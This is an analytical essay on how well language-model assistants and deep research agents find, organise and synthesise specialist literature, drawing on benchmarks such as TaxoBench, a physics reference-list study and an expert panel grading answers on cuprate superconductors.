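# Language models as literature aids and sources of ideas for specialist research

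## Two uses of language models in research, and how they are judged

A language model is a program that predicts text. After further training it can answer questions, and researchers use the resulting assistants in two ways. As a literature aid, an assistant finds and summarizes papers, and explains what they establish together. As a source of ideas, it proposes questions, hypotheses or approaches. Specialists who try either use often complain that the answers are correct but too general to be of much use.

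Many requests mix the two uses. For example, answering "what has nobody tried on this material?" takes a literature search and then an idea. The two uses still need different tests. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tools for every stage of research, explains that a reader can check a literature review against existing papers, while the worth of an idea depends on experiments that nobody has run. The survey judges reviews by whether the citations support the claims, whether the coverage has major gaps, whether the account is coherent, and whether its statements rest on evidence. It judges ideas by their novelty, feasibility, clarity, significance and eventual impact. Impact can take years to show, so a score given when an idea first appears mostly reflects how promising it looks.

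Researchers can also tolerate more error in suggested ideas than in literature reviews, so a model's success at one is weak evidence about the other. If a model suggests twenty research ideas and nineteen are poor, a researcher who can spot the good one has lost an hour. A review with the same error rate would be worthless, and even one missing paper can do damage. Kong and colleagues point out that when a review overlooks a competing method, the omission carries over unnoticed into the ideas and the manuscript that build on the review.

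### What a specialist wants from an answer

A correct summary may serve a newcomer to a field well, but a specialist could have written it. In *Why I Think Academic Deep Research — or at Least Deep Search*, Tay (2025), a librarian who follows these tools closely, calls the short answer with citations "just a teaser" for an academic researcher, who must still open the papers for context, nuance and method.

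The best source for a fuller account of what is missing is *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025), for which Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues assembled a panel of twelve experts on the cuprates. These copper-oxide ceramics conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. They date from 1986, and physicists still disagree about why they conduct this way. The panel wanted an assistant that makes such disagreements clear. It also wanted each experiment put in historical context, since some early results kept an outsized importance while others turned out to be misguided. Above all, it wanted critical judgment, the ability to separate what an experiment measured from how the researchers interpreted it.

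One of the panel's cases illustrates placing a claim in time. Early papers reported evidence that the electrons in one class of cuprates pair up in a pattern called s-wave, and later work revised that view. An answer that cites only the early papers may describe each accurately and still mislead the reader about the field.

In another case, the panel asked what evidence supports a quantum critical point in the cuprates (roughly, a phase transition at absolute zero). It listed ten lines of evidence that a full answer should cover, from a peak in the specific heat to kinks in the speed of ultrasound. Some of the key papers never mention quantum critical points. A physicist connects them to the question because, in theory, such a point would produce the effects they describe, but their wording alone would not reveal the connection.

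Specialists have read the famous papers, so much of the value of a search lies in the obscure ones, which can be hard to obtain. Guo and colleagues had to get 961 of the 1,726 experimental papers in the collection they built from publishers because no free preprint was available.

This applies beyond superconductivity, though superconductivity is an extreme case. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026), which studies the same literature, describes knowledge at the frontier as implicit, dependent on context and often contested, with no clear benchmark for correctness. Without such a benchmark, someone who knows the field has to read the answers, which makes evaluation labor-intensive. The cuprate panel gave text a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each of four criteria: balance between perspectives, factual completeness, succinctness, and support from evidence. A more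 complete answer tends to be less succinct, and a generic answer can do quite well on succinctness.

Graders also need to distinguish whether a sentence is faithful to its source from whether it is true. Tay, in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, gives the example of a sentence stating that the Earth is flat, with a citation. If the cited document makes that claim, the sentence is faithful to its source but still false. Similarly, the s-wave answer above cites its sources faithfully but is misleading as a whole, and a check that only compares sentences with their sources would pass it.

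### How developers make an assistant

Whether training is to blame for general answers depends on which training one means, and there are several stages.

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the internet (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Everything developers do to the model after this stage is called post-training.

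Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning on examples. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists of questions or instructions followed by good answers. After enough of these examples, the model replies "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

Developers next train a reward model. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and from many such choices the reward model learns to give any answer a single score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the assistant from changing too much from its starting version. As Lambert explains, fine-tuning adjusts the model one token at a time towards a given text, whereas RLHF compares whole answers and also shows the model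 what to avoid. Because the score is only a proxy for human approval, it can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. Direct preference optimization, a popular and simpler method, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs of answers. Many people call that RLHF too, and "preference training" is a convenient name for both.

Finally, developers apply reinforcement learning to tasks that a program can check. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on post-training, contrasts this stage with preference training, which uses a learned judge instead of a program such as a unit test or an exact match with a known answer. Mathematics and code suit the method best. A unit test can't check whether a literature review is good, so for such open-ended tasks developers have lately turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria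 that another language model scores one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this makes the training depend heavily on how well that model judges.

The mix of training methods has changed a lot in a few years. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used about 10,000 fine-tuning examples, then a reward model, then RLHF, and little else. Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024, used about a million examples and a million preference pairs, followed by about 10,000 checkable problems. DeepSeek's R1 relied mainly on large-scale training on checkable reasoning problems and used preference reward models in the last stage to polish the result. In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models and then use all of them to teach one final model.

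Comparing a base model with the finished assistant measures the combined effect of all these stages, so a difference between the two does not show that RLHF is responsible. Isolating the effect of preference training requires copies of the same model saved before and after that stage, and the companies behind the leading assistants do not publish those.

Lambert describes a common view that the base model already has most of the ability and post-training draws it out, though he thinks this view fits light post-training better than the heavy post-training now usual for frontier models. If the view is even partly right, a model that gives a bland answer may have better ones that it seldom produces after post-training.

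### Answering from documents

A model's knowledge is fixed when training ends and may be incomplete or out of date. The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches passages from a document collection and the model answers from those as well as from what it learned in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks this process into steps. The system first cuts the documents into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, a retriever looks for the passages that match it best. A further step may reorder or trim these, and the system then puts the remaining passages into the model's prompt with the question.

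A search system can match passages to a question in two ways. The older method counts shared words. It takes little compute and works surprisingly well, particularly for rare names and identifiers, but it misses passages that express the same meaning in different words. The newer method turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Many systems combine the two. Embeddings handle paraphrase fairly well, but they may not find the ultrasound paper in the cuprate example, because its relevance to a question about quantum critical points depends on a piece of physics.

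In the simplest systems the search runs once, so a bad first query spoils everything after it. A deep research agent can recover because, as Tang and colleagues put it, the model itself decides while running whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of these agents, divides their work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report. In practice the agent repeats the middle stages. It splits the request into smaller questions, searches, reads the results, revises its understanding of the topic and searches again until it has enough to write a report with citations.

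Academic versions add some habits of human researchers, such as following the citations from one relevant paper to the next. They also use a language model to judge the relevance of each paper, so a search takes minutes instead of seconds. Tay thinks this longer search is the real advance and cares less about the report that follows. It helps to consider the search and the report separately, because a tool may find the right forty papers and then write something bland about them. Tay thinks the report should only orient a reader in an unfamiliar area, with a timeline, the founding papers and the open questions. The person who will sign the finished review should still write it.

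### Precision, and three things called recall

Precision and search recall measure how well a search did. Suppose 40 papers are relevant to a question, and a search returns 25, of which 20 are relevant. Precision is the share of the papers found that are relevant, here 20/25 or 80%. Search recall is the share of the relevant papers that the search found, here 20/40 or 50%. A longer list usually raises recall but lowers precision. If the search returned 100 papers and 36 of them were relevant, recall would rise to 90% and precision would fall to 36%.

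Precision is easy to measure by reading the papers a search returns. Measuring recall requires a complete list of the relevant papers, which nobody has in most fields. Both measures also count every paper equally, so they don't show whether a search found only papers that everyone in the field has already read.

"Recall" has two further meanings in discussions of language models, and they have nothing to do with searching.

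Output recall is the share of the valid answers to a question that a model produces. If specialists recognise ten plausible explanations for an odd measurement, and a model asked about it a hundred times gives only three of them, its output recall over those attempts is 30%, however much the wording varies. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) defines the idea more generally, using a reference distribution of good texts. Precision is the proportion of the model's outputs that are plausible under that distribution, and recall is the proportion of the distribution that the outputs cover.

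Output diversity is a looser notion. It is how much the answers differ from one attempt to the next, regardless of their quality. Raising the temperature, a setting that gives unlikely words a better chance of being chosen, can increase it. But if a model starts adding nonsense to its three explanations, its output becomes more diverse without getting any closer to the other seven.

Factual recall is the ability to state a fact that the model learned in training. To test it on the same example, a researcher would name the seventh explanation and ask the model to describe it. A model might pass that test for all ten explanations and still list only three when asked an open question. It would have excellent factual recall but poor output recall, and a researcher who did not know the other seven explanations would not find out that the model could describe them.

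The claim that RLHF "reduces recall" could therefore mean three different things. It is most plausible for output recall, because preference training makes some answers more likely at the expense of others. This does not imply that the model has lost any facts. Search recall depends on the index, the retriever and access to papers, which preference training does not change. At most, preference training could reduce search recall indirectly, if it makes an agent less varied and the agent keeps writing the same few queries.

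### The complaint as a hypothesis

A testable version of the complaint is that when a specialist asks about the edge of a field, the assistant's statements are mostly true but leave out things that another specialist would have thought worth including. The comparison is with another specialist because people leave things out too, especially if they have ten minutes to reply. For research ideas, the equivalent claim is that the suggestions cluster around a few familiar directions. Both claims are separate from the charge of making things up, which is a serious fault, because an answer can contain nothing invented and still be shallow. In *Now in Nature* (2026), the research institute Ai2, which develops its own literature tool, accuses general-purpose systems of citing irrelevant work and inventing sources.

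If the complaint holds, there are five main possible causes. The assistant may have access only to abstracts and free papers. The retriever may match words and miss relevant work that uses different ones. An obscure result may appear in too few training documents for the model to have learned it. The prompt, whether written by the user or built into the product, may be cautious. Guo and colleagues, for example, had to instruct Google's NotebookLM to assume a reader with a PhD in physics. Preference training may also be responsible, if the people who compare answers tend to favour the safe and familiar one.

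Several of these causes could operate at once, but they lead to different predictions. Giving the model the full text of the right papers should help a lot if the problem is access or retrieval, but only a little if it is preference training. If preference training is the cause, a copy of the model saved before that stage should produce valid answers that the finished assistant rarely gives.

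## Tests against published reference lists and outlines

Since most fields have no complete list of relevant papers, testers usually measure search recall against a list that specialists have already published. A tester takes a review article, gives the model only the article's topic, and counts how many of the article's references the model finds. A program can do the counting, so the test can cover thousands of papers without a panel of graders. The drawback is that the test treats one group's choice of papers as the right answer.

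### Finding the papers that survey authors chose

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built such a test, *TaxoBench*, from 72 surveys of research on language models. The surveys have about 355 citations each, and each includes a diagram that divides the field into categories. Together the diagrams classify 3,815 papers, about 53 per survey. In November and December 2025 the team gave seven deep research agents the title of each survey and asked for a structured list of papers on the topic.

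OpenAI's agent, which ran on the model o3, did best and found 20.92% of the papers. Google's Gemini found 15.23% and xAI's Grok 12.82%. The other four (Perplexity, DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao) found between 3% and 7%. Most of the papers the agents listed were not in the surveys. OpenAI's agent listed about 35 papers per survey, and about 11 of those were among the survey's 53. Even a perfect list of 35 would have included only 67% of the survey's papers, so short lists explain less than half of the shortfall.

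These figures are rough. Three repeated runs of OpenAI's agent averaged 17.76%, so the headline figure is one of its better results. Differences in the prompts may also have lowered some agents' scores. The prompts for DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao limited them to papers on the preprint server arXiv, and because of a template error, Gemini's prompts gave the topic of every survey as "LLM alignment".

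The team later repeated the test with three newer models that had web search. The new prompt described the topic in neutral words, because an agent that knows a survey's title can look up the survey and copy its references. In the first round, agents had found the survey itself in 119 of 504 runs, mostly Qwen's. Qwen3.8-Max had the best recall in the new test, at 25.14%. It listed 171 papers per survey, nearly five times as many as OpenAI's agent had listed earlier, and found about two more of the papers each survey cites. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 23.75% with 94 papers, and Kimi K3 reached 20.89% with 66.

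Zhang and colleagues did not ask other specialists to search for papers on the same topics, so nobody knows whether a specialist would have found 30% of the papers or 80%.

The counts also don't show why papers were missed. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined agents' step-by-step logs and described several habits that would lower recall. Some agents stop before they have enough evidence, and some rely on snippets in search results instead of opening the pages. Agents may miss other papers because of paywalls.

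Another possibility is that agents can find a paper but don't know that it belongs in the review. A different kind of test gives this some support. In *SciExplore*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models paragraphs from scientific papers with the citations removed and asked for the missing references. OpenAI's agent restored 59.91% of them. Gemini 3 Pro restored 13.69% from memory and 49.40% with a search tool. There were only 14 of these tasks, and the models date from late 2025 or earlier, but the agents did far better with a specific claim to support than with only a topic. If this holds up, a specialist who can say exactly what kind of evidence is missing should get more out of a search than one who asks for the literature on a subject.

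### Eight physics projects

Researchers starting a project usually ask about narrower topics than the broad, popular ones that surveys cover. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models on eight planned projects, with topics ranging from fading active galaxies to the debris left by laser machining.

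For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic listed up to 50 of the most important papers and wrote a few sentences on the project's background and goal. Other students with no experience of the project then pasted those sentences into a standard prompt for three systems available in mid-2025. Each system could also list up to 50 papers per project. The experts listed 194 papers in total, and the systems listed 701.

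| | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT Deep Research | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| References listed | 219 | 157 | 325 |
| Also on the experts' lists | 17 | 18 | 11 |
| Share of the experts' 194 references | 8.8% | 9.3% | 5.7% |
| Not on the experts' lists, but relevant | 118 | 119 | 157 |
| Irrelevant | 84 | 20 | 157 |
| Irrelevant share of the system's list | 38% | 13% | 48% |

Hell and colleagues describe the overlap as below 6%, which is smaller than the shares in the table because they divide by a different number. For ChatGPT Deep Research, the experts' list of 194 papers and the system's list of 157 contain 333 different papers in total, and the 18 that appear on both lists are 5.4% of these. Search recall divides the 18 by the experts' 194 instead, which gives 9.3%. The first figure falls whenever the system adds a paper the experts didn't list, even a good one, so recall is the better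 guide here, though it is still very low.

The matching rule was also strict. The experts and the systems sorted their papers into reviews, highly cited papers, recent papers and others, and a match had to have the same title and category. If the expert labelled a paper "recent" and the system labelled it "other", it counted as two different papers. But the rule probably excluded few matches. In the first count, the systems had listed 655 references that the experts had not. In a later count that ignored the categories, the total was 641, and the number for ChatGPT Deep Research did not change.

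The most encouraging result is that ChatGPT Deep Research found 119 relevant papers that the expert had not listed. Including the 18 papers on both lists, the experts accepted 137 of its 157 references. Its list therefore had a precision of 87% in the opinion of the people who would use it, although its recall was 9%.

The bar for "relevant" was fairly low, however, because the experts marked only the papers they considered irrelevant, and the test counted every other paper as relevant. An expert may also have seen some of the 119 and left them out as less important. The experts had room for more papers, since their lists averaged 24 and the limit was 50. At the very least, the experts' lists were incomplete, and a researcher who ran both searches would have had more papers to work with.

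The papers the system missed are more worrying for a specialist. It found 12 of the 51 papers that the experts had classed as highly cited, but only 6 of the 102 they had classed as recent. This is consistent with a bias towards famous papers, which other experiments have measured more directly.

Hell and colleagues also noticed that the systems stayed close to the words of the prompt. One project asked whether a massive Yang–Mills field could have driven inflation, the rapid expansion of the very early universe. The expert chose 14 papers, several of them on the basic theory of such fields with no connection to cosmology. ChatGPT-4o listed 37 distinct papers, nearly all about inflation and related models, and 4 of them were on the expert's list. In July 2026 the team repeated this one project with a much newer model, ChatGPT Pro 5.5. It too kept to cosmology, listing 44 papers, of which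 4 were on the expert's list.

This resembles the problem with the papers on cuprate experiments that never mention quantum critical points. Comparing the models with the expert is a little unfair, since the models had only a few sentences about the project and the expert knew where the idea had come from. A user could make up some of that difference by telling the model more. The test also covered only one project, so it is weak evidence of how far newer models have improved in general.

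### Invented and faulty references

The same study checked the 641 model-generated references that the experts had not listed, comparing the title, first author, year and journal with the real record. Of these, 211 (33%) were correct on all four, 408 (64%) belonged to a real paper but had at least one error, and 22 (3%) referred to papers that do not exist.

The three systems differed a lot:

- ChatGPT Deep Research invented no references, and 22% of its references had errors.
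- ChatGPT-4o invented one, and 76% had errors.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash invented 21, or 7% of its references, and another 75% had errors.

The most common error was a wrong first author, found in 306 of the 399 faulty references that the team could trace through a working link. The title was wrong in 181. Such errors are a nuisance when the paper is easy to find, but they matter more if a researcher copies the reference into a manuscript without opening the paper.

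The 3% figure for invented papers may be too low because of how the team checked the references. They first followed each reference's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to a paper. If that failed, they tried the link, and if that failed too, they searched for the title. An invented paper with another paper's DOI would therefore count as a real paper with errors. In 54 cases, all four fields disagreed with the paper that the DOI or link led to. Some of these may have been real papers with a wrong DOI, but others may have been invented. If all 54 were invented, the rate would be 12%.

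ChatGPT Pro 5.5 did much better in the one-project test. All 40 of its references that were not on the expert's list were correct in every field. That sample is large enough to rule out an error rate close to ChatGPT-4o's, but not one of a few percent. Hell and colleagues think the improvement comes more from better use of search tools than from the language model itself. That would fit the mid-2025 results, where the system that searched most thoroughly also made the fewest mistakes.

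Invented references were a real but uneven problem in mid-2025. Accuracy can improve quickly without any improvement in coverage. On the Yang–Mills project, the older model's references were mostly faulty and the newer model's were all correct, but both models found the same number of the expert's papers.

### Whether human lists are a fair target

Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, object to treating any human reference list as the right answer. They support this objection with tests on RollingEval-Jun25, a set of 250 computer science papers posted in June 2025, after the training cutoff of every model they tested. A system receives one of these papers and has to find the works it cites.

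Their own system works in three steps. First, a language model reads the paper's abstract and writes ten search queries, which go to three scholarly databases. The system then collects the references of the papers it has found, and the references of each newly collected set, for up to three rounds. This process, called citation chasing, makes the pool of candidates grow very quickly. Finally, the system ranks the pool by how relevant each candidate looks.

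Database searches alone never got recall above 20%. Adding citation chasing raised it above 80%, but this required a pool of about 10,000 papers. The best version of the system found 22.2% of the references in its top 100 candidates, close to the agents' result on the surveys. It found 51.9% in its top 1,000, but only about 19 of those 1,000 papers were actual references. Following citations can therefore find most of the right papers, but it is hard to pick them out from the rest.

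The system may also have had access to the reference lists it was being tested on. Sahu and colleagues removed the bibliography and in-text citations from each query paper before giving it to the language model. But the query papers are on arXiv, one of the three databases, and the search queries come from their abstracts. If a search returned the query paper itself, the system would next collect that paper's references, which are exactly the papers it is supposed to find. They describe no rule to prevent this. Their instructions for one of the ranking methods give a score of zero to any candidate that duplicates the query paper, but by then the system would already have collected its references. Until someone repeats the test with the query papers blocked, 80% is best read as an upper estimate.

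The team also checked the human reference lists by having a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, rate how closely each cited paper matched the subject of the citing paper. The model had the full text of the citing paper but only the title and abstract of the cited one. It rated 51% of the human citations as moderately relevant or better. For equally long lists taken from the top of the system's ranking, the figure was 86% to 88% with the two best ranking methods.

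These ratings don't show that the system chose better references. Many of the low-rated citations were to tools the researchers had used, such as PyTorch, a software library, and Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. There is good reason to cite these, but an abstract about an optimization method won't look relevant to a paper on accessibility. Sahu and colleagues accept that such citations are legitimate, but they find it hard to defend the fact that nearly half of the human citations scored below the "moderately relevant" line.

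The judge has its own problems. The ranking methods choose papers by comparing the query paper with each candidate's title and abstract, and the judge does much the same thing, so its ratings probably agree with their choices most of the time. Nobody checked those ratings against the ratings of human readers. The judge would also probably give a low rating to the ultrasound paper in the cuprate example, which is the kind of citation that a specialist is best placed to add.

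The team also looked for favouritism. About 12% of the human citations went to work by the authors themselves or a past co-author, compared with about 7% of the papers selected using the best rankings. This difference of 5 percentage points is too small to explain much of the gap in rated relevance, which is about 35 points. The judge even rated the citations to the authors' own or co-authors' work slightly higher than the rest.

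The objection applies most to tests that use a paper's whole bibliography, which may include papers such as PyTorch that a search by topic shouldn't find. The survey test counts only the papers in the survey's diagram of the field, which should leave out most software and standard methods, so a low score there is harder to dismiss. But when a popular topic has hundreds of similar papers, two experts might easily pick different ones as examples, and a recall of 25% would then look worse than it is.

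### Sorting the right papers into an outline

A synthesis has to find papers and then relate them to each other. An outline is one part of the second step that a program can score. In the second half of their test, Zhang and colleagues removed the need to search by giving models the titles and abstracts of the papers each survey had used. They asked for an outline that placed every paper under a heading.

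The experts' outlines were deeper than the models'. Depth is the number of levels of headings, counting the topic at the top but not the papers at the bottom. An outline that goes from "AI research" to "language processing" to "text summarization", and then lists papers, has a depth of three. The 72 published outlines have an average depth of 4.86. In each of the team's 70 runs with late-2025 and 2026 models, the average depth was between 2.99 and 3.97.

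The prompt may explain the shallow outlines, since it included a sample outline with only three levels. The team tested this on four late-2025 models. Replacing the sample with a five-level one made little difference to most of them, adding between 0.17 and 0.76 levels. A direct instruction to build about five levels worked better. Three of the four models then reached at least four levels, including GPT-5 at 4.86.

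But the deeper outlines were worse. GPT-5's outlines went from about 20 lowest-level headings to 35, while the experts' averaged 14. Two-thirds of GPT-5's headings now held a single paper, compared with 17% of the experts'. Its agreement with the experts about which papers belong together halved. To add a useful level, a writer has to find a distinction that divides a group of papers into smaller groups, but GPT-5 mostly gave individual papers their own headings.

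Depth in this sense differs greatly from what specialists mean when they call an answer shallow, since an outline with three levels could still be insightful. The team also chose only surveys that print a diagram of the field, and people who write such surveys may subdivide topics more than most. The fragmentation is better evidence for the specialists' complaint, because it shows a model adding detail without adding structure.

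Adding a summary of each paper to the late-2025 models' input did not help much, and several of the better models then agreed less with the experts. Greater reasoning effort improved agreement for three of the eight 2026 models and reduced it for the other five.

For comparison, the team asked two computer science researchers or graduate students to sort the papers of ten surveys. Their outlines had average depths of 4.60 and 4.70, almost the same as the published ones, which seems to show that the shallow outlines are peculiar to models. However, one of the human-made outlines, which the paper prints in full, weakens this comparison. It groups and orders the papers exactly as the published survey does, with slightly different headings, such as "Tool Development" for "Tool Creation". Someone working from titles and abstracts alone would be unlikely to produce such a close match. The annotators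 were told not to look up the surveys, but at least this outline does not look independent.

Models did reasonably well at the simpler task of deciding which papers belong together. Across those ten surveys, their agreement with the published groupings was 36%, on a scale where chance gives 0 and a perfect match gives 100%. The two annotators agreed with each other at only 23%, so there are evidently many reasonable ways to group the same papers. The models agreed with one another at 46%, which means that models from seven different companies produced groupings more alike than those of two people. With only two people to compare, this is only a hint of the sameness that researchers have studied more carefully in models' ideas and writing.

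Comparison tables are a harder test than outlines, because every cell needs a specific fact from a paper. In 18 tasks, Tang, Fang and colleagues asked agents to find the papers on a topic and fill in a table that experts had designed. OpenAI's agent again did best, getting 30.14% of the cells and 18.59% of the rows right. Some of the shortfall comes from failed searches, since an agent cannot fill in a row for a paper it didn't find.

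### Breadth and depth in a finished report

The tests so far score lists, outlines and tables. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores the content of a finished report, with separate marks for how many parts of a topic it covers and how deeply it covers each one.

The test cases come from trees of linked Wikipedia articles. Each tree starts with one article and follows links to related articles for up to three steps, and each connection in the tree is a fact about how two things are related. A test case consists of the starting article and ten main branches with all their sub-branches, about 300 facts in total. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes a natural-sounding research request about this material without listing the facts. The agent sees only the request. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checks which of the facts appear in the agent's report.

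The breadth score weights the ten branches equally, so a report that ignores four of them loses a lot. The depth score is higher when a report follows a chain of connected facts outwards from the starting article. It gives the most weight to the best-developed branches, and a distant fact earns less credit if the report skips the links that lead to it. The overall score for a case is the square root of breadth times depth, so a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on the other.

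The benchmark has 144 cases in 24 subject areas. In results published in October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall coverage of the 16 agents at 57.04%, with 53.09% for breadth and 61.91% for depth. Grok 4.5 followed with 50.98%, and OpenAI's o3 agent had 49.45%. All 16 agents scored higher on depth than on breadth, but this doesn't refute the complaint about shallow answers, because only the depth score gives more weight to a report's best branches. The two scores are useful for comparing agents with each other, but they can't show whether agents in general are deep or broad.

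There is better evidence for the scoring than for the relevance judge in the dispute over reference lists. Gemini's verdicts on 3,695 individual facts agreed closely with those of human reviewers. Three experts also rated 72 reports without using the tree, and their rankings correlated with the benchmark's at about 0.8. So the scores seem to reflect qualities that knowledgeable readers notice.

They can't measure coverage of a research frontier, because everything in the trees comes from Wikipedia, and a specialist would already know most of what Wikipedia has on their subject. It is therefore surprising that half of the facts are missing, since they are basic, free and easy to find. But omissions are also to be expected, because no report of normal length would mention 300 particular facts that nobody had asked for by name.

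The source a model searches also seems to affect its score. Qwen3.8 Max reached 31% for breadth with its own web search, but 47% in a set-up where it could search only a stored copy of Wikipedia, which included the pages used to make the test. The second set-up also organized the research differently, so the source may not explain the whole difference.

Scores also depend on which model builds the test. When Huang and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 instead of Claude Opus 4.8 build ten cases, Claude Opus 5 still came first among four agents, but its average fell from 57% to 40%. Its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 percentage points to 2.6.

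## Literature syntheses graded by specialists

In three studies, specialists graded language models' syntheses of research literature and reached very different verdicts. Researchers in computer science, physics and biomedicine preferred one system's answers to those written by other researchers. A panel of superconductivity experts judged six systems unfit for serious scholarly use without expert oversight. Two meteorologists found three syntheses of a small literature mostly accurate, but disagreed about how much insight they contained.

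### Six systems and the cuprate panel

The cuprate study tested whether a system gives better answers when it draws only on papers that experts have vetted. Guo and colleagues started from 15 review articles that their panel recommended and collected everything those articles cited. The newest review dated from 2020, so they added 28 later experimental papers. A language model then sorted the resulting 3,279 papers into theory and experiment, and the team kept the 1,726 experimental ones. The panel also wrote 67 questions, some with a single number as the answer and others about disputes that physicists have not settled.

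Four of the systems could search the web: ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5. The other two answered from the vetted papers. They were Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents a user uploads, and a retrieval-augmented system that the team built around Gemini 1.5 Flash. The team's system could also show figures from the papers. The team collected the answers in December 2024 and removed the systems' names. Nine of the experts then graded the answers, each taking some of the questions.

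NotebookLM was clearly the best on balance, completeness and support from evidence. Guo and colleagues conclude that grounding answers in curated literature improves them, but their own system, which had the same 1,726 papers as NotebookLM, did not differ significantly from any web system on completeness. The published significance tests also imply that it did worse than ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini on support from evidence, because NotebookLM's lead was much more clear-cut over it than over those three. The team blames the simple method their system used to retrieve passages from the papers.

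NotebookLM also had the benefit of a tailored prompt. The team told it to summarize the major points of view, to prefer experiments to theories, and to give numerical results for each view. They also supplied a glossary of materials and terms. The grading criteria reward balance and evidence, so some of NotebookLM's lead may come from these instructions and not from the papers. (NotebookLM is a Google product and several of the researchers work at Google, but the blind grading is a reasonable safeguard against favouritism.)

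The instructions may also have made the answers longer. The original paper describes NotebookLM as slightly more succinct than the web systems, but *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, by two members of the same team (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), describes it as the least succinct of the six systems. The answers printed in the original paper fit Venugopalan and Kim's description better. When asked for a concise answer about quantum critical points, NotebookLM gave three perspectives and an analysis of how they relate before its "concise answer".

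### What the best answers left out

The panel expected ten lines of evidence for that question. NotebookLM's closing summary had four points. Two were on the experts' list: electrical resistance that rises in proportion to temperature, and a peak in the specific heat. The third, a change in the Hall coefficient (which indicates how many charge carriers a material has), roughly matched another item on the list. The fourth was a comment on how steeply the resistance rises. The team's own system included about the same evidence. Neither system mentioned the kinks in the speed of ultrasound, the large thermopower (a voltage produced by a temperature difference), or the X-ray measurements.

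According to the panel, the systems matched the words of the question and so missed papers that never use the term "quantum critical point". Paywalls can't be the reason, since the papers were in the collection. A request for concision excuses some omissions, but NotebookLM left these papers out even though it wrote several paragraphs.

NotebookLM showed a different weakness on the question of how electrons pair up. It correctly reported that most evidence favours a pattern called d-wave. It also listed the outdated s-wave claim about one class of cuprates and added that other evidence pointed to d-wave in some of these materials, but it did not explain that the d-wave view had replaced the s-wave one. The instruction to present different perspectives probably made this worse, because giving every past view its own heading makes a settled question look open. The panel thought that NotebookLM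 sometimes put too much emphasis on competing views.

The same answer contained plain errors. It attributed a result about the pairing pattern to neutron scattering, which does not probe that pattern, and it cited two papers unrelated to cuprates.

The systems did much better when a question had a definite answer. All six gave satisfactory replies when asked at what chemical composition a certain change in the electronic structure of one cuprate occurs. But none could take a measurement from a graph. For a question about the size of magnetic vortices, the experts wanted a particular image in which the vortices are visibly about 100 ångströms wide. Neither of the two systems that showed images found it. The panel most wanted the systems to separate measurements from their interpretation. A system that can't read the data can hardly do this, because it has to rely on what a paper's authors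 wrote about the data.

Guo and colleagues did not ask physicists to answer the same questions, so we don't know what a good postdoc would have scored given an hour. The test also covered only first replies, and several panel members reported better answers when they asked follow-up questions.

### Tracking opinion paper by paper

One way to avoid confusing old claims with new ones is to have a model assess each paper separately and a program put the results in order. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues did this with about 18,000 papers, the most-cited tenth from each year, drawn from 179,538 publications on superconductivity between 1950 and 2025. GPT-5-mini scored each paper from 0 to 5 on how strongly it supported each of nine proposed mechanisms, and 5,446 papers supported at least one.

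The totals show a shift that physicists would recognize. The early literature mostly supports the idea that electrons pair up through vibrations of the crystal, but after the discovery of the cuprates, support splits among several rival mechanisms. The model also linked mechanisms to the experiments that usually test them, such as magnetic fluctuations to neutron scattering.

This is encouraging, but it is a much weaker check than blind grading, because no panel independently scored a sample of the papers. The team repeated the scoring of 50 random papers with reworded prompts, different settings and different models. The scores stayed similar, and changing the model made the most difference, but a model can make the same mistake every time. Also, only about 30% of the full collection supported any mechanism, so a random 50 would include about 15 papers with anything to score.

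Counting the support for a mechanism also doesn't show how strong that support is. Cheng and colleagues tried to account for some of this by multiplying each paper's score by its citations and by a factor that favours newer techniques. At the rate they chose, a 40-year-old technique counts for 14% as much as a new one. The adjustment raises the apparent support for fluctuating waves in electron density as a mechanism in the cuprates. A physicist who trusts an old technique could reject both the adjustment and the resulting increase.

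The team acknowledges that the method doesn't fully separate findings from interpretations, or show whether one paper cites another to support or criticize it. The method is useful for tracing what researchers have believed and when, but readers have to judge who was right.

### OpenScholar and the one-hour expert

The most favourable result comes from OpenScholar, a system for literature questions built by the University of Washington, Ai2 and several partners. Asai, He and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, and *Nature* published the final paper in February 2026.

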